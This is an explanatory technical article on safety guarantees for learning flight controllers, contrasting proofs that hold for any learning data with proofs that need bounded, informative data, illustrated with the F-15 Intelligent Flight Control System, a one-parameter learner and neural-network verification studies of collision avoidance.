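# Safety guarantees for learning flight controllers that depend on their input data

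## Learning flight controllers and the two kinds of safety claim

A flight control system turns commands from the pilot or autopilot and sensor measurements into movements of the ailerons, elevators, rudder and other control surfaces. On most aircraft, the rules for doing this don't change after engineers approve them, but a learning flight controller updates some of its own parameters during flight. These parameters are usually the weights of a neural network, which are adjustable numbers that determine how its many simple, connected units turn an input into an output. NASA and its partners developed such controllers mainly to keep an aircraft flyable after damage or a mechanical failure that nobody could model beforehand.

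A learning flight controller updates its parameters from a sequence of measurements and errors, called its learning data. Its behavior on a given flight depends on this data, which nobody has seen yet when deciding whether the aircraft may fly. Two kinds of safety claim address this problem. An input-independent claim holds for every possible sequence of learning data, while a data-dependent claim holds only for sequences that meet a stated condition, such as a limit on sensor noise. The data-dependent claim is usually more informative.

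### What an inner-loop controller does, and why it might learn

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, divide flight control software into an outer and an inner loop. The outer loop is an executive program that runs on yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the landing gear is down or whether the speed exceeds the maximum. The inner loop is the feedback loop that steadies the aircraft. It compares the desired state, such as a pitch rate, with the measured state and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. In a learning controller, the learning normally happens in the inner loop, supervised by an outer loop that does not learn.

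Engineers usually design the inner loop around a linear model of the aircraft:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx + Du

Here x lists the states to be controlled, u the control inputs and y the measurements. In a conventional design, the matrices A, B, C and D hold constants that engineers identify before flight. The controller multiplies the error, its integral and its derivative by constants called gains and adds the results. Gains that are too high make the controller over-correct until the commands oscillate wildly, while gains that are too low leave the aircraft sluggish or even unstable. For decades, control engineers have had good methods for finding the stable range of constant gains.

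Now suppose an aileron stops responding. The entries of B that describe its effect drop to zero, and gains chosen for the old B no longer suit the aircraft. The aircraft may still be flyable with its working surfaces and engine thrust, but that requires a new way of controlling it. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, counted at least ten aircraft that had suffered major flight control failures in the previous thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths.

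Jacklin and colleagues warn against using learning where a simpler method will do. Their example is gain scheduling, in which engineers compute sets of gains on the ground for a list of flight conditions, and the flight computer selects the set that fits the current airspeed and altitude. This works well when the designers can list the conditions, but no list can cover every failure, because a control surface can jam at any angle or lose any fraction of its area.

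A controller can learn in two ways. Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022), in *Neural network-based flight control systems*, explain the difference with a model of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f and g are unknown functions. An indirect adaptive controller estimates f and g and computes its commands from the estimates. A direct adaptive controller skips the model and learns the command, or a correction to it, from the tracking error. The mathematics of the updates turns out to be much the same, and nearly every scheme of either kind follows one rule:

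new parameter = old parameter + gain × error

In the indirect case, the error is typically the difference between the sensor measurements and the values predicted using the current parameters. The learning gain sets how much the parameters change in response to a given error. A pilot with a damaged aircraft needs the controller to learn something useful within a few seconds, which favors a high gain. But a high gain can drive the actuators to their limits or excite aircraft motions that the model leaves out.

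### The F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System

According to Emami and colleagues, the largest programme in the field was the Intelligent Flight Control System, which NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a heavily modified F-15B fighter. *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes the programme's first generation, an indirect adaptive system in which three pieces of software supply a model of the aircraft to a fourth, the control law.

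The model consists of 26 stability and control derivatives. Each gives the change in a force or turning moment on the aircraft per unit change in another variable. Hageman and colleagues follow one of them through their paper, the change in pitching moment with angle of attack, which largely determines how the nose responds when the aircraft meets the air at a steeper angle.

A pre-trained neural network supplies the baseline. Engineers trained it on the ground with wind-tunnel data, and its weights are now frozen. In flight, it takes in the flight condition and the surface positions and returns all 26 derivatives. The sample specification that Mackall and colleagues give limits each of the network's eight inputs to a set range. For example, a Mach number above 1.6 becomes 1.6 before it reaches the network, and an altitude below 5,000 feet becomes 5,000.

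Real-time parameter identification, the next component, estimates derivatives by correlating the aircraft's responses with the movements of its surfaces over the latest ten seconds of flight data. It cannot estimate all 26 because it cannot separate one surface's contribution from another's. On this aircraft, several surfaces move together in roll and yaw, and the canards (small wings ahead of the main wing) follow the angle of attack on a schedule. The engineers therefore had the algorithm estimate 13 derivatives and take the other 13 from the pre-trained network.

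Even those 13 estimates are only good when the aircraft is moving enough. If the pilot holds steady, there is nothing to correlate. Excitation is the degree to which the data vary enough to reveal the parameters being learned. Because it can be too low, the software tests each estimate before anything else may use it. Two tests check the size of the estimate's standard and relative error, another requires sufficient excitation in the relevant axis, and the last requires the estimate to pass the standard-error test for a set number of frames.

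The learning component is a second neural network, called a dynamic cell structure. It stores the difference between the identified derivative and the pre-trained one as a function of flight condition, and it trains only on estimates that have passed the tests. Each of its nodes represents a region of flight conditions, and it adds nodes where its error is large. The controller always receives the sum of the pre-trained value and the learned correction, and uses it to recompute its feedback gains, ten times a second according to Mackall and colleagues.

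In a simulation, Hageman and colleagues altered the aircraft's pitching-moment derivative. Because the pre-trained network was frozen, it kept returning the old value. The identification algorithm found the new value while the pilot was making brief back-and-forth stick movements, but lost it during a smooth deceleration without them. The online network then supplied the value it had learned earlier.

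The second generation of the programme was a direct adaptive system, with a neural network acting on the feedback errors. The flights of both generations belong with the test evidence. The first generation illustrates the safety argument more clearly because it had both a network that engineers could examine in its final form before take-off and one that they could not.

### Why past data defeat ordinary testing

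Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification serves its purpose. The reference standard for airborne software at the time was DO-178B. According to Jacklin and colleagues, the standard requires software in service to behave as it did during verification and validation.

A frozen network can satisfy that. Its output depends only on its present input, so a tester can sweep through the inputs, compare the outputs with known values and expect the same outputs in flight. Mackall and colleagues give this as the reason the pre-trained network is easier to verify. A learning controller's output also depends on its weights, which depend on every input it has received since learning began. A test result therefore describes the controller that exists after one particular input history.

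There are far too many possible histories to test. If each measurement could take only ten distinguishable values and the controller updated 40 times a second, ten seconds of flight would allow 10^400 different sequences of learning data. Testers of ordinary software also face more cases than they can run, and they rely on the cases they pick being typical. Sheldon and Mili (2004) write in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods* that a test supports a conclusion about operation only if the test environment is at least as demanding as the operating environment. They consider it usually doubtful that test data represent the whole range of inputs. That doubt is greatest for a controller meant to cope with failures that nobody foresaw.

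Harmful input histories can also include ones that a tester would not think to try, such as an uneventful flight. Jacklin and colleagues describe a controller that learns well enough to fly smoothly. Its commands then hardly change, while sensor noise makes the measured state appear to move. The learning algorithm keeps fitting its model to these data and, if it is not interrupted, tends towards a model in which the controls have no effect. Engineers can stop the learning at intervals or add small deliberate movements to keep the data informative, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very hard to verify.

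Adaptive software behaves deterministically if it gets the same inputs and starts from the same initial conditions, a point Jacklin and colleagues credit to Santhanam. The update rule involves no chance, so if w₀ is the initial weights and h is the sequence of learning data, the weights at any later step are a function of w₀ and h. The word "non-deterministic" often appears in discussions of certification, and NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a public fact sheet on the F-15 project, uses it to describe the project's software, but it is wrong if taken literally.

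This matters because engineers can replay a recorded flight and get the same weights again, and a mathematician can prove things about the controller step by step, as about any other program. But it does not let them predict which h will occur. They also cannot always control w₀, since a pilot may switch the learning on in mid-flight or the computer may restart there, and learning from different starting weights can settle on different answers. Jacklin and colleagues accept the reply and see the real problems as showing that the learning converges, that it does so repeatably and fast enough, and that it stays stable. These problems all concern what happens across many sequences h, which is why the two kinds of claim differ.

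### The two claims

Let h stand for a whole sequence of learning data, from the first measurement to the last. An input-independent claim has the form

for all data sequences h, P(h)

where P is some property of the controller's behaviour when it receives h. "Every weight stays between −2 and 2" could be such a property. A data-dependent claim has the form

for all h in H, Q(h)

where H is the set of sequences that satisfy a stated hypothesis. "If the noise never exceeds 0.1 and the inputs vary enough, the estimate comes close to the true value" is a claim of this form. About a sequence outside H it makes no statement. The controller may do perfectly well there, or it may not.

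Sheldon and Mili propose a general notation for verification results that can express both kinds of safety claim. Each result gives the probability that a system meets a specification, under an assumption. Both kinds of claim have probability one once proved, but they differ in how much they assume about the data. Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, searches for the assumption and the guarantee together. He writes templates for both and uses an algebra program to solve the resulting formula for a direct adaptive flight controller.

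A weaker hypothesis excludes fewer sequences, so its H is larger. The comparison is strict when one set contains the other. A bound on the noise, with no assumption about its distribution, allows a sensor that always reads 0.1 too high, one that drifts slowly, and one whose errors come at the worst moments. Assuming also that the errors are independent and average out to zero rules out such patterns or makes them improbable. With the same Q, the claim under the weaker hypothesis implies the claim under the stronger one. The input-independent claim is the extreme case, where H contains every sequence.

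The phrase "data-dependent" has another meaning in the neighbouring field of neural-network verification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) applies it to properties such as robustness. A network f is robust around a point x̂ if every input within a small distance ε of x̂ gives an output within a small distance δ of f(x̂). The property is called data-dependent because the points x̂ come from a dataset. Verifiers in that field check statements of the form "for all x, if x meets the precondition then f(x) meets the postcondition", where x is a single input and f is a network with fixed weights. These statements resemble data-dependent claims about a learning controller, but a proof of robustness for the current weights does not carry over to the weights after another thousand updates. The paper's guarantees for any input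 likewise apply to any single input to a network that has stopped learning.

### A small learner

A learner with one parameter is enough to show how the two claims work. Suppose that a control surface responds according to

y = θφ + n

where φ is the commanded movement, y the measured response, n the noise, and θ the unknown effectiveness of the surface. The controller holds an estimate θ̂. After each measurement it computes

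θ̂ + γφ(y − θ̂φ)/(1 + φ²)

and, if the result lies outside the range from −2 to 2, replaces it with the nearer end of that range. The outcome is the new θ̂.

This is the general update rule with its parts filled in. The error is y − θ̂φ, the measured response minus the predicted one. The constant γ is the learning gain. The factor φ gives the correction the right sign and puts more weight on large movements, which provide more information about θ. The method is called the normalised gradient step because it divides by 1 + φ², which prevents a very large movement from producing a very large correction. The replacement at the end is an example of projection, which returns a learned parameter to a preset range whenever an update would take it outside.

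Suppose a surface with θ = 1 loses part of its area and θ falls to 0.4. With φ = 1, γ = 0.5 and no noise, the controller predicts 1 and measures 0.4. The error is −0.6, the correction is −0.15 and the new estimate is 0.85. The next update lowers it to 0.7375. If a faulty sensor then reads 100, the unprojected estimate is about 25.6, and projection reduces it to 2. This is still far from the true value of 0.4, but it is within the range that the rest of the controller can be designed to handle.

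The example also shows why Q can be stronger than P. P must hold for all sequences, including those that contain no information about θ. If φ is zero at every step, then y is pure noise, and an aircraft with θ = 2 yields exactly the same data as one with θ = −2. No estimate can be close to both values, so no learner's estimate can be proven to approach the truth for every sequence. Such a proof becomes possible once H excludes the uninformative sequences.

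A data-dependent claim has another drawback besides covering fewer data sequences. In flight, the controller helps produce its own learning data, because φ includes its command, so its actions can take the data out of H. This happens with the smoothly flying controller of Jacklin and colleagues when its commands stop varying. An input-independent claim is unaffected, because it covers every data sequence, including any that the loop of controller and aircraft produces.

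### Assumptions about the data and about the aircraft

Even input-independent claims rest on assumptions. The claim that projection keeps θ̂ between −2 and 2 assumes only that the computer executes the code correctly. A claim that the aircraft stays stable whatever the data would be about a physical object, so proving it would require a model of the aircraft. Rushby points out in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that this was already true of conventional controllers. Engineers verify them against a model and use safety margins to allow for the ways a particular airplane differs from it, such as dents, dirt and weight distribution.

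The F-15 system makes both sorts of assumption. It assumes about the data that the pilot's inputs excite the aircraft enough, which the identification software tests during flight. It assumes about the aircraft that the 13 derivatives taken from the pre-trained network are correct. Hageman and colleagues acknowledge that if these derivatives are wrong, the other 13 estimates shift to compensate. The individual numbers may then be wrong even though the model as a whole still predicts well. The wind-tunnel data behind the pre-trained network came from a version of the aircraft with rectangular engine nozzles, but the aircraft that flew had round ones. Hageman and colleagues suspect that this mismatch degraded handling in pitch during the 1999 flights, before any online learning was on board.

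In the small learner, the limit on n and the requirement that φ vary are assumptions about the data. The assumptions about the aircraft are that its response is proportional to φ, that θ lies between −2 and 2, and that θ does not change while the controller is learning it. The two kinds overlap because n includes both sensor error and anything the equation leaves out, such as a bending wing or a gust. A bound on n is therefore partly a bound on the model's error, and a sensor manufacturer's data sheet can support only part of it. The controller can check whether φ varies because it has the values of φ, but it cannot isolate n, because separating n from the measurement would require the true θ.

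## Proofs that hold whatever the data

Engineers can prove some properties of a learning controller without knowing anything about the noise n. These properties concern the program's own numbers, such as how large a weight can become or how far a command can move in one step. The proofs are usually short because the software enforces a limit as the last step of a calculation, whatever the earlier steps produced.

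### Meeting a specification after every possible history

*Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* (Mili, Jiang and colleagues, 2004) proposes a general framework, based on refinement, for reasoning about systems that learn in service, and reports preliminary results for concrete neural networks.

A program refines a specification if, for every input that the specification covers, the program produces an output that the specification allows. Sheldon and Mili define correctness as refinement and rank specifications by strictness. The strictest is the exact function that the program computes as written, followed by the requirements and then a safety property, which is a minimal condition that the program should meet even if it is otherwise incorrect.

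Nobody can write down a learning controller's exact function before flight, because it changes with every update. The requirements normally include good tracking, which nobody can prove for data that contain no information. But a safety property R may be weak enough that every function the controller could become satisfies it. If S_h is the controller after the data sequence h, the claim to prove is that S_h refines R for every h.

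Sheldon and Mili also give a rule for combining results. If a program meets one specification with probability p and another with probability q, and the two events are independent, it meets both with probability pq. Independence is hard to defend when the results come from two test campaigns on the same software, but it doesn't matter for two proofs, since both probabilities are one. Engineers can therefore prove limits on the weights, the commands and the commands' rate of change separately, and then rely on all three together.

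Some of the same researchers came to doubt how much could be proved. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, report that their earlier formal work showed that the learning data strongly influence behaviour, and conclude that continual monitoring is the most promising approach. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, call existing traditional techniques "practically useless" for online adaptive systems. That is a fair description of attempts to prove good learning for arbitrary data, but it is too sweeping, because simple limits are easy to prove.

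### Projection and what it leaves open

In the small learner of the previous section, the last instruction of every update returns a number between −2 and 2. This proves that if the initial estimate is also in that range, every estimate the controller uses is too, whatever the values of φ, y and n.

If the true θ lies between −2 and 2 as well, the estimation error can't exceed 4, the distance between the two ends. The bound holds even if the sensor is broken or reports the movement of the wrong surface, but bad data can still produce an error of 4. If θ = −2, φ = 1 and γ = 0.5, one reading of 100 moves the estimate to 2 from any starting point in the range.

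An error bound of 4 is very weak, because a controller that never learned and kept its estimate at 0 would have a guaranteed error of at most 2. Learning makes the guarantee worse, so the argument for it has to rest on claims about how the controller performs when the data are good.

The bound says even less about tracking. Suppose the controller wants a response r and therefore commands φ = r/θ̂. The surface delivers

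(θ/θ̂) r

plus noise. If θ̂ = 2 and θ = −2, the aircraft responds by the right amount in the wrong direction. If θ̂ is close to zero, the command becomes enormous.

Engineers can improve on this by narrowing the range, if they can justify assuming that no failure reverses the surface and that its effectiveness always stays between 0.2 and 2. With projection onto that range, the estimation error is at most 1.8 and the command is at most five times r. But the response can still be anywhere from a tenth of the desired one to ten times as much, which no pilot would accept. The narrower range is also a stronger assumption about the aircraft. If the whole surface breaks off, θ is 0, and projection keeps the estimate at least 0.2 away from the true value for the rest of the flight.

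Projection is more useful for recovery after a faulty reading. Recovery still depends on good data, but projection limits the error from which it starts, whatever the data. Sheldon and Mili distinguish correctness from recoverability preservation. Fault tolerance depends on the latter, which allows a system to be in error as long as it can still recover. In the earlier example, with the true θ at 0.4, the faulty reading of 100 moved the unprojected estimate to about 25.6 and the projected one to 2. If the sensor then works perfectly and φ stays at 1, each update removes a quarter of the remaining error. The projected estimate comes within 0.1 of the truth after 10 updates, while the unprojected one needs 20.

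"Any data" has to include values that aren't ordinary numbers. In standard floating-point arithmetic, dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number" (NaN), and any test of whether NaN is greater or less than something returns false. A projection that only checks whether a value is above 2 or below −2 would let NaN through. An extremely large φ could cause this in the small learner, because φ² overflows to infinity. The proof therefore has to cover the flight computer's arithmetic as well as the algebra, and the code needs an explicit check for NaN.

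### Limits on commands and on their rate of change

Unlike projection, which restricts what the controller stores, an output limit restricts what it commands. Suppose a conventional controller supplies most of the command and the network adds a correction, which the software limits to 5 degrees of surface movement in either direction. The network can then never move the surface more than 5 degrees from the conventional command, whatever its weights or design.

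A rate limit restricts how much the correction can change from one step to the next. At 40 steps a second, a limit of 0.05 degrees per step allows 2 degrees per second, so a correction that starts at zero needs at least 2.5 seconds to reach the 5-degree limit. This gives the pilot or other software a known minimum time to react.

These limits also apply to good corrections. Suppose the small learner may change its estimate by at most 0.05 per update. The faulty reading of 100 then does little damage, but when the surface really loses effectiveness and θ falls from 1 to 0.4, the estimate needs at least 12 updates to follow. A fixed limit is the same whether a sensor or an aileron has failed, so engineers have to choose it with both in mind. A controller with very tight limits may be unable to help with the failures it was built to handle.

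### Ranges through the layers of a network

The structure of many neural networks limits their outputs to some extent. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. If that function is the hyperbolic tangent, the neuron's output lies between −1 and 1 for every input. Suppose the last layer adds the outputs of 20 such neurons, each multiplied by a weight, and projection keeps these weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The network's output then stays between −10 and 10 for all inputs and all weights in the earlier layers.

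Another common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its output has no upper limit, so the analysis must start from limits on the network's inputs and work through every layer. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron from those in the previous layer.

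Interval arithmetic gives safe bounds, but they are often wider than necessary because it treats the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, attribute much of the excess width to the wrapping effect, which occurs even without any non-linear activation. For example, if a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. If that box is rotated by another 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is twice as wide as the original square. After eight rotations the square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Krukowski and colleagues adapt two kinds of arithmetic that track how the values depend on each other, and obtain much tighter bounds.

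### Verifying a frozen network over its whole input range

A verifier can prove much more about a frozen network than a bound on its output. For example, it can prove that the network never commands a descent when another aircraft is just below.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes the verifier's task as a search for a counterexample, an input that meets the property's precondition but leads to an output that violates its postcondition. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the precondition, including those no tester would have tried.

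*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives a small example of the search. The network has one input, from −5 to 3, and its output must stay between −2 and 12. The verifier first applies interval arithmetic to the whole input range and gets an output range from 0 to 13. This exceeds the upper limit, but the excess may only be an artefact of the method. The verifier therefore splits the input range at −1. The two parts give outputs from 2 to 10 and from 0 to 5, which both lie within the limits, so the proof is complete.

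Splitting the input range into smaller pieces helps because fewer neurons can switch between the two cases of a ReLU within each piece. If the sum entering a neuron keeps the same sign over a whole piece, the ReLU is linear there and the verifier loses no precision. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow for both cases. In the worst case, a network with N ReLUs has 2^N combinations of cases, or about 10^81 for 270 ReLUs. Mandal and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

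### Two studies of collision avoidance

The most demanding examples in aviation come from collision avoidance. The networks in these studies approximate large precomputed tables of advice for pilots and do not learn in flight.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) aimed for a safety guarantee without a time limit. Many tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings cover only a fixed number of seconds. With differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion, an engineer can prove that a whole set of permitted actions is safe. For a car following another, the set might always allow full braking, but other accelerations only when the distance is large enough for the current speed.

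The method reduces such a proof to a check on the network. One formula describes the states from which the car or aircraft can still stay safe, and another describes the actions permitted in each state. The verifier searches for one of those states where the network chooses a forbidden action. If none exists, the safety proof applies to the network for unlimited time.

They applied the method to networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, 270 ReLUs in total. There are nine possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The study covered every combination of a height difference up to 8,000 feet, an own vertical speed up to 100 feet per second and a time to horizontal conflict between 6 and 40 seconds, as long as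 the other aircraft stayed in level flight. The result depended on the advisory that the system had given before:

| Previous advisory | Result | Running time (hours) | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
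| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the system advises the pilot to climb, then switches to a strong descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. "Safe" also has a narrow meaning here. The analysis ignored "clear of conflict" advisories, and when Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two cases in the table that had passed.

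*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the input space into cells. Its networks are smaller, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons and four continuous inputs. For each cell, a verifier finds which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. If there is more than one, the algorithm splits the cell and checks the pieces the same way, down to a minimum size. Most of the small cells therefore lie along the boundaries where the network's advisory changes.

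The running time depends heavily on how cells are split. Katz and colleagues estimate that a uniform grid of the smallest cells would take about 16,000 seconds. Splitting only undecided cells, but along every dimension, took 2,500 seconds. The fastest version took 656 seconds. It first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If the results disagree, it splits the cell without calling the verifier and uses the pattern of disagreement to choose which dimensions to split. In the worst case, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits controllers that receive a few physical quantities but would fail for one that receives camera images.

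They then compute an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. Where a cell allows several advisories, they assume the worst one, and they assume that the aircraft moves to the worst cell it could reach.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Teuber and colleagues described their 270 ReLUs as the state of the art for verifying properties that cover a network's whole input range. Tools for local robustness sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but the two figures are not comparable because these tools check only the surroundings of single inputs, a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A flight controller needs guarantees that cover the whole input range.

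Recent progress on speeding up verification has been uneven. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied a technique that stores intermediate results from one proof and reuses them in the next. The main experiments verified the local robustness of image classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons. The benefit varied widely with the network and how it was trained, and reuse sometimes made verification slower. The paper's own method, which decides where and whether to reuse results, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier technique.

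Designers can also make the network easier to verify. For a spacecraft docking controller, Mandal and colleagues reduced the two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, replaced the hyperbolic tangent activations with ReLUs, and started the spacecraft within 5 metres of its target instead of 150. Such changes are reasonable for a research benchmark, but they show how much designers may have to simplify the original problem before a proof succeeds.

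### Why the next update cancels the proof

Each of these results applies to only one particular set of weights. For example, suppose a network has a single ReLU and multiplies any positive input by a weight w. If the input never exceeds 3 and w is 4, the output never exceeds 12. If a small update raises w to 4.01, the output can reach 12.03 and the proof no longer applies.

Redoing the whole proof after each weight update is far too slow. The fastest successful proof by Teuber and colleagues took about 17 minutes, and a controller that updates its weights 40 times a second would make about 40,000 updates in that time.

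One approach is to re-verify the network after each update but reuse most of the earlier work. Wei and Liu do this in three ways. They keep the previous division of the input range, since a small change in the weights rarely requires a new one. They replace each weight with a small interval around its current value, so one calculation covers all updates that stay within the intervals. If only the last layer changes, they also keep the results for the earlier layers.

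They tested this on a network that predicts human movement, with four layers and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. When all the weights could change, the average time fell from 11.55 seconds to 0.43, a factor of about 27. The often-quoted factor of 100 applies only when just the last layer could change, where the time fell from 11.40 seconds to 0.12. At 40 updates a second, even the last-layer version would lag about five updates behind.

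A flight controller could handle the delay by using its last verified weights until the new ones pass. It would then never use weights that had failed the check, so the verified property would hold for any learning data. But the controller might stop learning if its updates keep failing. In that case, Wei and Liu propose to stop and repair the network, but they leave the repair to future work.

Their result has two more problems as a model for flight. The verifier confirmed the property for only about 93 percent of the input range, with or without the faster methods. The speed-up also depends on slow learning. In the experiment, the largest change in a weight was around 0.0005 per step, and the gains shrank when the weights changed faster. The method therefore helps least after a sudden failure, when a flight controller has to change its weights quickly.

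*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives conditions under which a verifier can safely reuse combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out when it checks new questions about a fixed network. These conditions do not cover reuse after the network changes, because a combination that is impossible with the current weights may become possible after an update.

### One proof for all permitted weights

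The other approach is to prove the property for a set of weights before take-off, then use projection to keep the controller's weights in that set. In the single-ReLU example, the output stays at or below 12 for every w between 3 and 4. If projection keeps w in that range, this one proof covers all future updates.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, develop this idea for larger networks. They search for the largest connected region around the current weights in which a verifier can certify that every point meets the specification. They then project any update that would leave the region back into it. The guarantee holds regardless of the data and the learning algorithm. Their experiments concern forgetting in models that learn one task after another and the fine-tuning of large pre-trained models, so they provide no evidence about flight control.

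The calculation is harder than for a frozen network because the weights now vary along with the inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that certifying a box of weights as safe requires carrying the whole box and the whole input range through the network together, while showing that the box is unsafe requires only one input for which every set of weights in the box gives a bad output. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes another difficulty. A standard method chooses between an upper and a lower bound according to a weight's sign, but the sign is unknown when the weight's interval includes zero.

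Exact answers are possible in principle. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) proves that all networks whose weights lie within a distance ε of given values are safe if and only if a certain system of constraints has no solution. Interval methods need less computation, but their bounds get looser as networks get deeper, which according to *SafeAdapt* (2026) limits the size of the region they can certify. A small region may be of little use to an aircraft whose dynamics have just changed greatly.

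Restricting learning to the last layer simplifies the problem here too. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) describes a projection that adjusts only the output layer. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and acts as a linear controller in each. The hidden layers determine the regions, so training only the output layer can't change them. The projection can then choose output weights that put every region's controller in a set already known to be safe.

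The learning network of the F-15 programme also adds nodes as it learns, so a proof for a fixed list of weights wouldn't cover the network after it grows. The engineers would have to set a maximum number of nodes and prove the property for every size up to that maximum.

### The model of the aircraft

Proofs about collision avoidance and docking concern physical motion, so they depend on a model of the vehicle. Teuber and colleagues include equations of motion in the theorem itself. Mandal and colleagues use a linear approximation of orbital motion and a spacecraft mass of exactly 12 kilograms.

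Katz and colleagues allow for some uncertainty by assigning probabilities to different accelerations. In their model, the aircraft responds to an advisory one second late, and after any advisory to manoeuvre it accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. This is more realistic than assuming a perfect pilot, but the guarantee depends on the assumed probabilities being accurate.

The guarantee in *SafeAdapt* covers the original task, for which the designers certified the region of weights, but not the new task to which the controller adapts. This is a serious restriction for a controller that learns because the aircraft may be damaged. If the original task is to fly an intact aircraft, the guarantee does not carry over to one with a jammed elevator. Engineers could include a range of damaged aircraft in the model and prove safety for all of them, but the permitted weights would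 then have to be safe for every aircraft in that range, including those that need opposite corrections.

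## Proofs that need bounded and informative data

Proving that an estimate approaches the true value, or that the aircraft follows its commands closely, requires assumptions about the data that the limits in the previous section do not need. The usual assumptions are bounded noise and informative data, and each supports different conclusions.

### The small learner with bounded noise

Let θ̃ = θ̂ − θ be the estimation error of the small learner, and leave out projection for now. Substituting y = θφ + n into the update rule gives

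new θ̃ = (1 − a) θ̃ + a n/φ,  where a = γφ²/(1 + φ²)

Each update keeps a fraction 1 − a of the old error and adds some noise. If γ is between 0 and 1 and the noise never exceeds N in size, then

new |θ̃| ≤ (1 − a) |θ̃| + a N/|φ|

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old error and N/|φ|. An error above N/|φ| therefore shrinks, and an error below it cannot grow past it. If φ is constant and not zero, N/|φ| is the ultimate bound (strictly, the error eventually falls below any level above N/|φ|). With γ = 1, N = 0.05 and 20 samples a second, which is the rate of the F-15 simulation data that Liu and colleagues used, the size of the commanded movement makes a large difference:

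| Movement φ | Ultimate bound on the error | Time for an initial error to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 sample (0.05 s) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 3 samples (0.16 s) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | about 70 samples (3.5 s) |

For a damaged surface with θ = 0.4, an error of 0.5 allows an estimate of −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

The bound can't be improved without a stronger hypothesis. If a sensor always reads N too high, the error converges to exactly N/φ, because the learner attributes the constant offset to the surface. If instead the noise values are independent and have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and γ = 1, the standard deviation of the estimation error settles at σ/√(2 + φ²). For σ = 0.03 and φ = 0.1 this is about 0.02, compared with a worst case of 0.5 under the weak hypothesis.

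### What happens when the commands fade

Suppose φ shrinks as k^(−1/3), where k counts the samples, while the noise stays at N. The level N/|φ| then rises as N k^(1/3), or by about (N/3) k^(−2/3) per update. Each update closes a fraction of about k^(−2/3) of the gap between the error and this level, so the error stays about N/3 below it. With N = 0.05, the error is about 0.48 after 1,000 samples and 0.98 after 8,000, and it keeps growing. Every φ and every n in this sequence is bounded, so bounded noise alone does not guarantee bounded weights.

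A control loop can produce a similar sequence by itself. Suppose the target is a small constant response r = 0.02, and the controller commands φ = r/θ̂ while the sensor reads 0.05 too high. The predicted response is always 0.02 and the measured one is always more than 0.03, so every update raises θ̂, which makes the next command smaller. Starting from the correct value of 1, the estimate reaches 2 after about 1,700 samples, or nearly a minute and a half. Control engineers call this rise parameter drift. Without projection it would continue, roughly as the square root of the number of samples, and the surface would gradually stop moving.

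Projection stops the drift at the end of the permitted range. Another remedy is a dead zone, in which the learner skips any update whose prediction error is no larger than a set threshold. With a threshold of 2N, the learner updates only when |θ̃φ| is greater than N, and each such update shrinks the estimation error, so that error never grows, whatever the commands are. The drawback is that the learner may stop improving while its estimation error is still as large as 3N/|φ|, which for φ = 1 is 0.15 instead of 0.05. The designer also has to know N, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real noise exceeds it.

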